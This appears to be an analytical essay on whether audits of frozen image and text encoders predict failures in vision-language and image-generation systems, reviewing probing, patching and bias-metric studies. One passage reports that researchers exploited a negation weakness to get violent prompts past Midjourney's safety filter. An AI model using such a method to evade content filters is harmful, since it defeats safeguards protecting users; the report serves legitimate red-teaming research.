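Fu and colleagues also found that the VLMs chose each letter about as often with a real picture as with a blank one, and they infer that the models ignore the images. That inference is a little too strong, because the two sets of answers could have the same share of As and Bs and still differ from question to question. But the similar shares, together with scores near chance, suggest that most of the answers came from a bias toward certain letters.

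### Whether the direct reading is a fair comparison

The direct method had several advantages over the VLM. The researchers gave it the coordinates of the marked points, while the VLM had to find small red circles in the picture and read the letters beside them. For depth, they trained a decoder on a separate set of indoor photographs. The decoder used four of the encoder's layers, more than a connector like LLaVA-1.5's receives. In the odd-one-out task, the direct method compared one [CLS] vector per picture, while the VLM received all the pictures joined into a single small image.

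These advantages hardly affect the claim that the encoder holds the information. A simple rule like "pick the most similar vector" could not score 81.9% on four options if the vectors didn't distinguish the points. It is less clear how much of the information is present at the layer that feeds the connector, because the decoder may have used some from earlier layers. The advantages do make the reason for the VLM's failure less certain, since it may have been unable to find the circles or understand the question.

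Fu and colleagues ran further tests to narrow down the cause. They applied their direct method to the vectors at the image positions after the connector and after each layer of the language model. In most cases it worked about as well there as on the encoder, with some sharp drops in the last layer, so the connector had not destroyed the information. They put up to ten trainable vectors in front of the prompt and tuned them on 1,000 examples of each task. This should help if the model merely misinterprets the question, but the gains were small. They also gave the odd-one-out task to three VLMs that accept several images at once. LLaVA-NeXT and Phi-3-V stayed close to chance, and Qwen-VL reached 43.0%, well below the 59.8% from reading DINOv2 directly.

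Finally, they retrained one part of the VLM at a time on 5,000 examples of each task, with 16.7 million adjustable weights each time. Retraining the language model helped more than retraining the encoder or the connector on most of the tasks. It also reduced the model's bias toward certain answer letters. On low-level matching, about 49% of the original VLM's answers would have had to change for its proportions of As, Bs, Cs and Ds to match those of the correct answers. Retraining the language model cut this to 12%, compared with 36% for the connector and 50% for the encoder. The retrained language model also attended more to the marked points, so part of the original difficulty was probably in finding them, which the direct method never had to do.

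A fairer comparison would give the probe and the language model the same training. In October 2026, researchers who probed 14 frozen encoders on 3D tasks came close to this. In one task, the input is two opposite views of an object built from 10 to 15 coloured cubes, and the answer is the number of cubes of each colour. People got every count right for 93.3% of the objects, and the best of 16 VLMs did so for 7.2%. Probes on averaged patch tokens did no better than the VLMs, at 3.5% or less. But a probe that learned which patches to weight, trained on 800 extra objects, got 65.0% of the objects right from the connector's output in Qwen3.5-27B. The model itself scored 3.0% when asked directly.

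The researchers then trained that model's language part on the same 800 objects, with the encoder and connector frozen, and the VLM reached 68.6%. This equal training closed the gap between the probe and the language model, which had not been trained enough to use these particular vectors. So the third premise may hold for tasks on which a builder has trained the system, and a good audit result can indicate that such training is worth trying.

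However, the new skill of counting colours did not transfer well to a related question. Asked which colours were most common on an object, the retrained model was right 35.0% of the time from the pictures and 74.2% of the time when it received its own colour counts as text. It could count the colours without using those counts to answer a question they determine.

### Dog breeds and coloured grids

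Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, looked for where information is lost. They trained linear probes on the averaged tokens from the encoder and on those after the connector, then compared the results of both probes with the VLM's written answer. These are their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Task | Probe on encoder | Probe after connector | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
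| Everyday objects | 98.0% | 97.5% | 93.6% |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1% | 88.0% | 27.3% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |

The biggest loss is on breeds and species, and it comes after the connector. The probe had an advantage here too, because its training data labeled the vectors by breed. LLaVA-1.5's language model had to learn which vectors correspond to which breeds from its own training, and Chandhok and colleagues found that only 0.17% of its fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds. A larger language model helps somewhat. In LLaVA-NeXT, going from 7 to 34 billion parameters raised the accuracy of its written answers about dog breeds from 31.0% to 49.4%, while the probe on the encoder stayed at about 91%.

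A system may also recognise what a picture shows but lack the fact needed to answer the question. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, describe a model that confirms that a photograph shows a pale tussock moth, then says that this species, which is found in Asia and Europe, lives on the East Coast of North America. To sort such errors, they ask the question again with the moth's name in it. If the model now answers correctly, it had the fact but failed to retrieve it from the picture. If it is still wrong, it probably never had the fact. They caution that these categories describe how a model behaves under their tests and don't establish causes. An audit of the encoder would not detect either kind of error.

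The widest gap comes from a task that needs almost no knowledge. In *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a picture of a square grid of coloured cells and a key, such as white = 0, red = 1 and blue = 2, and has to write out the grid as numbers. The picture is always 512 pixels wide, so a grid with more cells has smaller cells.

GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, copied 97.3% of 6 × 6 grids perfectly but no 9 × 9 grids. Gemini 3 Flash copied 69.7% of 12 × 12 grids perfectly but none at 20 × 20. Counting only perfect copies exaggerates the drop, because a model that gets each cell right 99% of the time, independently, would copy just 44% of 9 × 9 grids perfectly (0.99 to the power of 81). Gemini's failures at 20 × 20 are partly due to occasional errors adding up over many cells, since it still got 87.8% of the cells right. This does not explain GPT-5-mini's failures,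 because it got only 65.6% of the cells right at 9 × 9 and 41.5% at 12 × 12, where guessing among three colours would give 33%.

Zhang and colleagues could inspect the internals of two other models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Neither copied any 9 × 9 grid perfectly, and on 12 × 12 grids Qwen got 35.0% of the cells right, barely better than guessing. The researchers froze both models' encoders and trained a small convolutional network to read the grid from the encoders' outputs. It read 32 × 32 grids (1,024 cells each) with 100% accuracy from both encoders.

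The language model may not account for the whole gap. Both systems merge neighbouring patch tokens to shorten the sequence, and the probe read the encoder's output before that step, so some detail may be lost in the merging. The probe had also trained on grids and gave all its answers at once, whereas a language model has to write hundreds of numbers in order without losing its place. In both open models, accuracy generally fell towards the right and the bottom of the grid, as expected if they lost their place while writing. That would still be a failure of the finished system, but an audit of the encoder would not have revealed it.

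### Estimating how many errors are under-use

All of these experiments compare average scores. The rate of under-use, written u below, is more useful to a builder. It is the share of a VLM's errors in which its internal vectors contained enough evidence for the right answer. Nobody can observe this rate directly, so Veikherman and colleagues estimate it with a probe and then put limits on how far the probe's mistakes could have distorted the estimate.

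The questions ask for the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph, for example "What is the color of the traffic light?" The probe, VELens, works inside the language model. A language model chooses each word by multiplying its final vector by a matrix, which gives a score to every word in its vocabulary. VELens applies the same matrix at every layer to the vectors for the image patches that cover the traffic light. For each patch, it computes the fraction of rival colours that rank below "red", then averages over the patches to get one number per layer. A logistic regression uses these numbers to predict whether there is evidence for "red". The picture comes before the question in the sequence, and each vector can draw only on what precedes it, so the patch vectors can't contain information from the question.

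A second probe checks whether the model has located the object, and the evidence counts as present only if both probes give a positive result. In the best version, this second probe measures the strength of attention from the words "traffic light" to the right part of the picture. Together, the two probes ranked a true attribute above a false one 95% of the time for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 91% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

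To get their limits, Veikherman and colleagues edit the pictures. One edit adds noise to the object, which makes the evidence weaker but leaves the right answer the same. The other blurs everything except the object, which makes the evidence stand out. Let m be the share of errors in which the probe misses the evidence, and m<sub>−</sub> the share after the noise. Let d be the share in which it finds the evidence, and d<sub>+</sub> the share after the blur. Their theorem is

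$$1-\frac{m}{m_-}\;\le\; u\;\le\;\frac{d}{d_+}$$

Invented numbers make the lower limit easier to follow. Suppose a VLM makes 1,000 errors. The probe misses the evidence in 200 of them (20%), and after the researchers add noise it misses the evidence in 800 (80%). Let K be the number of errors in which the evidence really was absent. The theorem assumes that the probe reports "no evidence" in these cases at least as often as it does for the noisy pictures, so at least 0.8 × K times. But it reported "no evidence" only 200 times in total. K is therefore at most 250, and at least 750 of the 1,000 errors are under-use:

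$$1-\frac{0.20}{0.80}=0.75$$

The upper limit is calculated the same way. If the probe finds the evidence in 80% of the errors, and in 88% after the blur, then under-use accounts for at most 0.80/0.88, or about 91%, of the errors.

On about 6,000 photographs, the probe found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. The lower limits on these shares are 77.5% and 61.0%. If these limits are right, both models made most of their errors despite having the information they needed.

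The limits depend on an assumption that nobody can check, because no one knows which errors truly lacked evidence. The risk is that the probe reports evidence where there is none. The greyscale experiments on objects with a typical colour showed that a probe can sometimes identify that colour, such as yellow for a banana, when the picture contains no colour. Noise hides the banana as well as its colour, so the probe may return "no evidence" more readily for a noisy picture than for a clear picture of a banana whose colour the encoder failed to record. If it returned "no evidence" for only 50% of the errors that lacked evidence, instead of the assumed 80%, K could be as high as 400 and the lower limit in the example would fall from 75% to 60%.

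The results also cover only three attributes and two 7-billion-parameter models, neither of them recent. They don't cover relations between objects, on which encoders have done poorly. And because VELens reads vectors inside the language model, it can show that visual evidence came through the encoder but not that the encoder failed to supply it. Evidence that VELens doesn't find may have been in the encoder's output and been lost before reaching those vectors, so the remaining 15.6% of LLaVA's errors and 30.0% of Qwen's can't all be attributed to the encoder.

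Veikherman and colleagues then tried to repair the errors by increasing the attention from the prompt's words to the object to about seven times its usual weight. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others, a difference that supports their diagnosis. It also made just under 5% of the previously correct answers wrong. But about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, even though the researchers had directed the model's attention to the right part of the picture.

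### Whether the model "knew" the answer

*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) gives reasons to be careful about describing these results as cases where the model knew the answer and failed to say it. Zhang tests three models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, on POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects. Zhang also applies the output matrix early, this time to the vector at the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. In 68.5% to 91.0% of the errors, depending on the model, the right answer was the top-ranked word in at least one middle layer.

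Zhang used activation patching to test whether these middle-layer states influence the final answer. This method runs the model on a question it gets wrong, replaces the internal vector at one layer and one position with the vector from a question it got right, and then continues the computation. If the answer changes, the vector influenced it. The answer became correct in 0 of 50 pairs of questions for LLaVA, 0 of 44 for Qwen, and 1 of 50 for InternVL3 at the best combination of layer and position.

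In one exception, on a finer scale, replacing the output of a single attention head in layer 20 of InternVL3 corrected 26% of the answers. But this head gave only 0.3% of its attention to the picture, and in a repeat test, random noise of the same size had nearly half the effect of the actual replacement.

The null result is weaker than it looks because of how Zhang paired the questions. The two questions in a pair always had opposite right answers, so that a model could not score by copying the other question's answer. Suppose the right answer is "yes" and the model says "no". The transplanted vector then comes from a question whose right answer was "no", and the test counts as a success only if the model switches to "yes". A vector that carried the answer and strongly influenced the output would push the model towards "no", which it was already saying, so the test could miss that influence.

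Another pattern in the data counts more strongly against the idea that the model knew the right answer. Zhang reports that the right answer was readable in 95% to 100% of the cases in which a model wrongly said "no", and in fewer than 5% of those in which it wrongly said "yes". A model whose middle layers favoured "yes" on every question, whatever the picture, would produce the same pattern, because those layers would hold the right answer for every wrong "no" and for none of the wrong "yes" answers. LLaVA-1.5 fits this explanation very closely, since 74% of its errors were wrong "no" answers and the right answer was readable in 74.5% of its errors. When Zhang added the middle-layer prediction back into LLaVA's final scores, it corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers and none of the 51 wrong "yes" answers, as a general push towards "yes" would do. InternVL3 fits less well, since by Zhang's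 own counts "no" was readable in about half of its wrong "yes" answers.

A readable answer does not show that the model derived it from the picture, because with two possible answers a fixed habit will be right about half the time. The colour questions used by Veikherman and colleagues are harder to explain by habit, since they have 11 possible answers and the probe reads the patches of the object itself. The grids are harder still, because no habit could reproduce 1,024 random cells. In those cases the vectors certainly held information about the picture that the system did not use. This is enough for an auditor to reject the third premise as a general rule, without deciding whether the model knew the answer.

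### Where the encoder was the limit

Some failures do start in the encoder. When Fu and colleagues read SigLIP directly on object affordance, it scored 24.8%, no better than guessing. They also found that when InternVL's encoder could not easily do a task by itself, the full VLM could not make up for this. Another method might have extracted more information from the encoders, but these cases showed no sign that the full systems were failing to use information the encoders held.

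Chandhok and colleagues attribute errors about spatial arrangement to the encoder too, because their probe on it scored only about 50%, but the encoder's output must have carried more information than the probe found. In their own table, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 63.0% of the same questions correctly and the 13-billion-parameter version 74.0%, while a language model without the picture scored 25.6%, close to chance. The probe probably missed much of the information about position because averaging the tokens had removed it.

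The coloured grids give the clearest case of a real limit. At 48 × 48, the probe's accuracy was 72.3% on Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder, down from smaller grids, but still 98.8% on InternVL3.5-8B's. At 64 × 64, where every patch has to represent four cells, the accuracies fell to 54.8% and 69.3%, respectively. Each encoder's errors were concentrated in weak spots that stayed in the same places when the grid size changed. Zhang and colleagues also found many of these weak spots in the original encoders, before any training inside a VLM, so a builder who starts from one of those encoders is likely to inherit them.

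Training inside the VLM had still improved both encoders a good deal. The probe could read 75.4% of the cells in a 32 × 32 grid from the original SigLIP 2 encoder and 100% from the version in Qwen3-VL-8B. An audit of the original encoder would have found a weakness that the finished system's encoder no longer had.

A stronger encoder did not make a system copy grids more accurately. The encoder in InternVL3.5 38B is about 20 times the size of the one in the 14B version, and the probe reads dense grids from it more accurately. Yet the 38B system got 39.6% of the cells right on 12 × 12 grids, while the 14B system got 46.2%. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 2B and 4B models have the encoder that does better at 48 × 48, but the 32B model copies grids more accurately. At 12 × 12, all of these encoders already carry practically every cell, so a better one has nothing to add.

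## Whether an audit of the encoder predicts failures downstream

The fourth premise of the argument for auditing once is that audit results predict system failures. Under-use already weakens this premise, because a system can fail on a distinction even when its encoder represents it. An imperfect prediction may still be useful, depending on what someone needs to know.

An audit could have high predictive validity (success at forecasting failures in systems that played no part in the audit's design) for one purpose and very little for another. A builder choosing between two encoders wants to know which will give the better system. A tester with limited time wants to know which kinds of input will fail, to try those first. An operator who can pass doubtful cases to a person wants to know which individual inputs will fail. Someone deciding whether to release a system wants to know how often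 it will fail.

Failure rates are the furthest from anything visible in an encoder. Suppose an audit proves that an encoder loses the difference between left and right, and that "left" and "right" are equally often the correct answer. A system with no other source of information will get half of those questions wrong. If 2% of the questions to a chatbot are about left and right, the defect spoils 1% of its answers. If 40% of a warehouse robot's commands depend on it, the defect spoils 20% of them. In general, the failure rate is

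$$R=\sum_k q_k\,r_k$$

where q<sub>k</sub> is the share of inputs of kind k and r<sub>k</sub> is the failure rate on that kind. An audit of the encoder can at best say something about r<sub>k</sub>. The shares depend on the users.

### Which kinds of input will fail

The correlation between CLIP's weak patterns and LLaVA-1.5's was an attempt to predict downstream failures, but it had only nine data points. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) made a larger attempt, using text encoders. It studied systems that generate images from written prompts, many of which at that time first encoded the prompt with CLIP's text encoder. If CLIP gives two prompts with different meanings nearly the same vector, the generator will probably draw similar pictures for both, and at least one will be wrong. *Eyes Wide Shut?* later applied the same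 idea to CLIP's image encoder.

The MultiMon system works in three steps. It first searches a large collection of sentences for pairs that CLIP encodes almost identically but a separate text encoder, DistilRoBERTa, does not (it gives them a cosine similarity below 0.7). The 616,767 photo captions in the COCO collection yielded more than 2.1 million such pairs. MultiMon then prompts a language model to describe the general types of failure shown by the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. Across two collections, GPT-4 identified 14 types, including negation, number, spatial relations, vague quantities such as "few" and "many", and who does what to whom. Finally, GPT-4 uses each description to write new pairs, such as a cat on top of a car and a cat underneath it.

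Tong and colleagues checked each type of failure by generating 82 new pairs and counting how many had a CLIP similarity above 0.88. All of the negation pairs did, compared with 1.2% of the pairs for homonyms (words with two meanings). When GPT-4 had to predict CLIP's failures without seeing any pairs, it produced only two of the 14 types, including homonyms. The homonym type may well have come from GPT-4's general expectations about encoders rather than from CLIP's behavior.

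To test whether the generators failed, the researchers took 100 of MultiMon's pairs and 100 from a baseline that followed the same steps but started from random pairs of captions. They assigned each pair to Midjourney 5.1 or one of three versions of Stable Diffusion, which made a picture from each prompt. Two authors, who didn't know which method had produced the pair, compared each picture with both prompts and decided whether it matched the first, the second or neither. A pair counted as a failure if they matched at least one of its two pictures to the wrong prompt or to neither. The generators failed on 80.0% of MultiMon's pairs and 20.5% of the baseline's.

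A failure rate of 80% is about as bad as guessing. If a generator ignored the difference between the prompts and the labellers could only guess, they would still match both pictures correctly in a quarter of the pairs, for a failure rate of 75%.

The gap between 80.0% and 20.5% probably overstates how much searching CLIP's vectors contributed. MultiMon looks for sentences that are easy to confuse, and some of its pairs would be hard for anyone to illustrate differently, such as a runner crossing the finish line and a runner who has just crossed it. The labellers judged that about 9% of MultiMon's prompts would give identical pictures. A typical baseline pair was easy to tell apart: a woman painting a landscape and a landscape painting on a wall. A stricter baseline would use pairs that are just as close in meaning as MultiMon's but that CLIP separates well.

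The forecasts were still useful. An auditor can target failures in a particular field. When the researchers asked for sentences relevant to self-driving cars, 74.6% of the new pairs passed the similarity threshold. They also used the negation failure to test Midjourney's safety filter. Within ten minutes they had written several prompts stating that something violent does not happen. These prompts got past the filter, and Midjourney produced gory pictures.

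To see whether the failures were specific to CLIP, the researchers tried 27 prompts on two generators with other text encoders. DeepFloyd, which uses Google's T5, failed on 70.8%, and OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which uses a proprietary encoder, failed on 69.3%. DALL-E 3 came out after they had published the prompts, so its result is close to a test of a forecast fixed in advance, but a weak one. The 27 prompts were examples of failures from the paper's figures, and the researchers graded the new pictures themselves and gave no failure rate for ordinary prompts. With 27 prompts, a rate of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 84%. Both generators also date from 2023, so the rates are little evidence about current ones.

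The result also makes it less likely that CLIP was the main cause of the failures. If generators without CLIP fail on the same prompts, an audit of another text encoder might have predicted much the same failures, and replacing CLIP might not have helped much. Tong and colleagues suggest that the training data of different encoders share the same gaps.

A new search on T5 found eight types of failure, including two that CLIP did not share: confusing pronouns such as "he" and "they", and confusing times of day. In the examples shown, these prompts produce wrong pictures from DeepFloyd, which uses T5, and correct ones from Stable Diffusion XL, which uses CLIP. We would expect this pattern if auditing an encoder predicts failures specific to it, but the evidence is only a handful of pictures.

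### Failures that depend on the connector's training data

Some failures are predictable even though the encoder has no defect. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, start from the question of whether a connector can handle a concept that never appeared in its training pairs. Suppose that, in the image encoder's vectors, "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes", and that the same holds in the language model's vectors. A linear connector that has learned where to send horses and stripes will then send zebras to the right place without ever having met one. They prove the general version. A linear map that takes every image vector v<sub>i</sub> to its matching text vector w<sub>i</sub> exists if and only if

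$$\sum_i a_i v_i=0\quad\text{implies}\quad\sum_i a_i w_i=0$$

for every choice of numbers a<sub>i</sub>. In other words, every such sum that holds among the pictures must also hold among the words.

Auditing the encoder doesn't predict failures downstream, at least in the encoders Gideoni and colleagues tested. They collected pictures for 15,455 analogies, such as king is to queen as man is to woman, and checked whether vector arithmetic put the right answer among the ten nearest concepts. It did so more than 75% of the time with text encoders, but less than 45% of the time with every image encoder. For instance, embeddings of images of countries and cities don't line up the way embeddings of their names do. They therefore predicted that a vision-language model would fail to recognise a concept left out of its paired training data, even if its encoder and language model had each learned the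 concept.

To test this, they removed concepts such as zebra, pizza and umbrella from the image-text pairs, dropping every pair whose text contained the word or whose picture CLIP rated as likely to show the object. They did this with five concepts for two small systems and with 15 concepts, spread over three training runs, for LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA-1.5's usual encoder, CLIP, has already learned from captions, so they replaced it with one trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. All the missing concepts are ImageNet classes, so the replacement encoder distinguished them. The table shows how often each system recognised the missing concepts.

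| System | Trained without the concepts | Trained on all the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Small retrieval model | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Small captioning model | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.5% | 87.3% |

Among its wrong answers, LLaVA-1.5 described one zebra as a black and white striped giraffe, and a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust. These descriptions show that the visual details reached the language model, which then failed to connect them with the right word.

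An auditor who probed this encoder for zebras would have found that it represents them and reported no problem. Predicting the failure requires a list of the concepts in the connector's training pairs, which the builder has but the encoder's auditor does not. Once someone knows about the failure, fixing it may take only a few training pairs. In an early run, the filter missed about 20 pairs with the spelling "tooth brush", and these made the model recognise toothbrushes much more often. Other missed pairs may explain part of the 21.5%, since a stricter filter roughly halved that figure.

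The experiment shows that removing the pairs causes the failure. The mismatch between image and text vectors may not be the reason, because a connector trained on a narrower range of pictures might generalise badly anyway. It is also unclear how far the result extends to systems built on CLIP or SigLIP, because those encoders were trained on pictures paired with text. The researchers avoided them for that reason.

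### Which encoder will give the better system

In *Law of Vision Representation in MLLMs*, Yang, Zhai and colleagues (2024) propose using two scores to rank encoders without building a system on each one. This would save a lot of computing.

The alignment score, A, measures how well a language model can predict a picture's caption from the encoder's output. For a picture I with a caption of T tokens, y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>T</sub>, it is

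$$A=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P\big(y_t\mid f(I),\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big)$$

where f(I) is the encoder's output after the connector. The score is averaged over 100 pictures, and values closer to zero are better.

The correspondence score, C, measures how well the encoder matches parts of objects across pictures. It works like Fu and colleagues' test of semantic correspondence, except that the match can be any point in the second picture, not just one of four candidates. C is the percentage of matches that fall close enough to the correct place.

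Yang and colleagues computed both scores for 15 settings and built a VLM on each, using LLaVA-1.5's training data and the language model Vicuna-7B. Seven settings were ordinary encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, in some cases at more than one size or resolution. Two combined CLIP with DINOv2. The other six were diffusion models, which are image generators used here as encoders. They then fitted the VLMs' benchmark results, Z, with a quadratic formula:

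$$Z\approx w_0+w_1A+w_2C+w_3A^2+w_4AC+w_5C^2$$

On average over four benchmarks of general visual ability, the formula accounted for 94.06% of the variation between settings (its R²). Some of that fit is expected from any formula with six adjustable coefficients and only 15 data points. With random numbers in place of the scores, the expected R² is 5/14, or about 36%, and the researchers got 36.90% when they tried it. The alignment score alone, with three coefficients, gave 91.48%. The usual correction for the number of coefficients lowers R² to about 90.8% for the full formula and 90.1% for the alignment score alone, so the correspondence score adds less than one percentage point.

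A bigger problem is the choice of settings. On MMBench, the six systems built on diffusion models scored between 29% and 53%, and the other nine scored between 58% and 67%. Any score that separates these two groups will get a high R². In Yang and colleagues' results, a yes-or-no label for whether the encoder is a diffusion model accounts for 83.5% of the variation on the same four benchmarks. The two scores together account for 80.55% without squared or product terms in the formula. Few builders need help avoiding diffusion models, and the 94% is little evidence that the two scores would help them choose between a CLIP and a SigLIP, which is where they do need help.

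The researchers also tested whether their scores could help choose the best setting. They trained complete VLMs for only four of the 15 settings, fitted the formula to those four results, and used it to rank all 15. The best setting ranked in the top three 87.72% of the time. Four settings chosen at random would include the best one 26.7% of the time (4 in 15).

This comparison makes the method look better than it is in a few ways. A formula with six coefficients can fit four points exactly in infinitely many ways, so the ranking depends partly on which fit the software returns. The 87.72% is an average over six benchmarks and leaves out two on which the method failed. SigLIP 2 was the best setting on five of those six benchmarks, and the large version of SigLIP was best on the sixth. A builder who always nominated those two would have included the best setting every time without training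 anything. That rule is easy to state in hindsight, but it means the six benchmarks were close to a single test.

These scores also depend on more than the encoder. Computing A requires a trained connector and a language model, so a builder who switches to another language model has to compute it again. Training a connector takes little compute compared with training the whole system, so this may be a sensible compromise. But the formula predicts an overall benchmark score, and a builder can't learn from that score whether the system will confuse left and right.

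Scores computed from the encoder alone can rank encoders in the wrong order, as they did with DINOv2 in Fu and colleagues' tests. The results here are similar. DINOv2 had a higher correspondence score than SigLIP 2 (24.5 against 16.8), but the VLM with DINOv2 did worse on MMBench (58.5% against 67.4%) and far worse on TextVQA, which requires reading words in pictures (14.3% against 47.2%). SigLIP 2 had a much better alignment score. The quality of an encoder's visual features seems to matter less than whether a language model can use them after a modest amount of training.

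This fit may be measurable without a trained connector. Gideoni and colleagues built 37 versions of LLaVA with different encoders of the same size and design. For each encoder, they measured how much the pictures it places closest together overlap with those whose captions the language model places closest together. Systems with more overlap did better on four tests of known VLM weaknesses, including MMVP. On two tests that depend mainly on reasoning, the correlation between overlap and performance was close to zero, which suggests that overlap isn't just a sign of a generally better system.

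However, 26 of the 37 encoders were fine-tuned versions of existing ones, many for narrow jobs such as detecting watermarks or closed eyes. As with the diffusion models, the measure may mostly separate encoders that a builder would consider from the rest.

### Which single inputs will fail

Predicting failure on a single image requires that image's own vectors. Ma and colleagues trained such a predictor, FailSAE, for CLIP when it classifies images by comparing them with class names. FailSAE applies their sparse autoencoder to the tokens from CLIP's second-to-last layer, averages each latent over the image's tokens and keeps the 300 most active. A small network then predicts whether CLIP's answer is correct and, if not, whether the cause is an ordinary mistake, a corrupted image or a deliberate attack.

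The researchers trained the predictor on images for which they already knew whether CLIP was right. These images included clean ones, ones with added noise or blur, and ones altered to fool CLIP. The main measure is AUROC, the probability that the predictor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen error than to a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 50%. For the CLIP model they studied most, AUROC was 93.9% on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 85.6% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 81.4% on ImageNet (1,000 classes). For three other encoders, AUROC on ImageNet was lower, between 70.5% and 75.0%.

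An AUROC of 81.4% is good, but the predictor would be less useful in practice than that score suggests. A threshold that correctly classifies 95% of one group (errors or correct answers) misclassifies 64.6% of the other. An operator who wanted to catch nearly every error would therefore have to check a large share of the correct answers too. Part of the score may also come from recognising damaged images, since noise and attacks caused many of the errors and the test images had the same kinds of damage as the training images.

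FailSAE predicts errors in CLIP's own similarity scores, after training on labelled examples of those errors. This is the main limitation for the argument that the encoder can be audited once, because LLaVA-1.5 doesn't use these scores and can interpret an image correctly even when they are wrong. To predict a VLM's errors in the same way, someone would have to build the VLM, collect its mistakes and train a new predictor on them, which would mean doing the testing that the audit was meant to replace.

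### How often a system will fail

The longest-running test of whether defects in a frozen encoder predict failure rates concerns social bias in text. Researchers had measured bias in word embeddings for years and developed ways to reduce it, assuming this would make systems built on the embeddings fairer. When Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues wrote *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), they knew of no study that had tested this assumption.

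The usual measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It takes two lists of target words, T<sub>1</sub> and T<sub>2</sub>, such as stereotypically male and female jobs, and two lists of attribute words, A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub>, such as "he, him" and "she, her". For each target word t, it computes how much closer t is to the first list of attributes than to the second:

$$s(t)=\overline{\cos}(t,A_1)-\overline{\cos}(t,A_2)$$

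The bar marks the average cosine similarity between t and the words in that list.

WEAT is the sum of s(t) over T<sub>1</sub> minus the sum over T<sub>2</sub>. It is positive if male jobs are close to "he" and female jobs are close to "she".

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared WEAT with the behaviour of finished systems. For systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, they measured how much better performance was on sentences that fit the stereotype ("the physician ... he") than on those that don't. For systems that detect hate speech, in English or Spanish, they measured how performance differed by the group that a message targeted. The embeddings were frozen in every system, so the study doesn't test whether bias survives fine-tuning. To get a wide range of bias, the researchers made some embeddings less biased than the originals and others more biased, either by changing the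 training text or by adjusting the finished vectors.

"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" found no relationship between bias in word embeddings and bias in the systems using them that held across tasks, languages and types of embedding. When the task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, WEAT, a measure of bias in embeddings, correlated moderately with the system's bias for embeddings made with the word2vec algorithm, but not for those made with fastText. For English hate speech, WEAT's correlation with the share of abusive messages detected was positive among embeddings altered after training and negative among those altered through the training text, so the two cancelled out. Two unaltered embeddings trained on the same collection of tweets led to opposite biases. With fastText, the detector's precision (the share of flagged messages that really were hateful)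 was ten points higher for messages aimed at men than for those aimed at women, while with word2vec it was four points lower. The paper advises researchers to measure bias in the application.

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) objected that the two sides of the comparison had measured different things. For example, one standard WEAT word list is about mathematics and the arts, whereas the pronoun test is about jobs. They repeated the experiment with 45 versions of each embedding, but took WEAT's word lists from each application's test data.

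With the standard lists, the correlation on the pronoun task was between −0.22 and 0.11. Matching the words raised it to between 0.83 and 0.91. On hate speech, matching the words hardly helped, and the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks differ because the pronoun test depends directly on which job word the system links to "he" or "she", while whether a message is hateful depends on more than its words. An audit may therefore predict best when the application does something very close to what the audit measured.

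Even the high correlations don't show that WEAT could rank embeddings that different organisations had trained on different text. The 45 versions all started from one set of training text and were made by deliberately strengthening or weakening the same associations that WEAT measures. That is a good way to show that these associations influence the pronoun system.

A strong correlation also doesn't show how often a system will fail. Despite a correlation of about 0.9, the pronoun system's F1 score (which combines precision with the share of cases found) still differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and other sentences when WEAT was zero. An auditor who took a WEAT of zero to mean that the system was fair would have been wrong. Converting an audit score into a failure rate requires measuring the rate in some finished systems and assuming that the next system resembles them.

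Word embeddings of this type are simple and old, and give a word the same vector in every sentence. Image encoders may behave differently. But a VLM has more trained parts between the encoder and the answer than these systems did, which is unlikely to make failure rates easier to predict.

### A fair test of an audit

None of these studies properly tests the fourth premise. In most of them, the people who designed the measure also chose the systems, and they often adjusted the measure to fit the results. In a fair test, different people would design the measure and choose the systems.

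The auditors would receive only the encoder's files and a description of how builders would use it, including the layer, the image size and whether the system takes patch tokens or a pooled embedding. They would publish their forecasts before seeing any results. Other teams would then build systems on the encoder, with connectors, language models and training data that the auditors had no part in choosing. A third group, which hadn't seen the forecasts, would write the test questions and grade the answers.

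Each kind of forecast needs its own score and a simple rule to beat.

| Forecast | What the auditors publish | How to score it | Simple rule to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better encoder | An order of encoders | Correlation with the order of the finished systems | Pick the newest encoder, or the one with the best ImageNet accuracy |
| Kinds of input | A list of distinctions that systems will miss | Failure rate on listed distinctions minus the rate on others | List whatever systems with unrelated encoders miss |
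| Single inputs | A risk for every test picture | AUROC | Use the finished system's own confidence |
| Failure rate | A predicted rate for each distinction | Average gap between predicted and actual rates | Predict the average rate of earlier systems |

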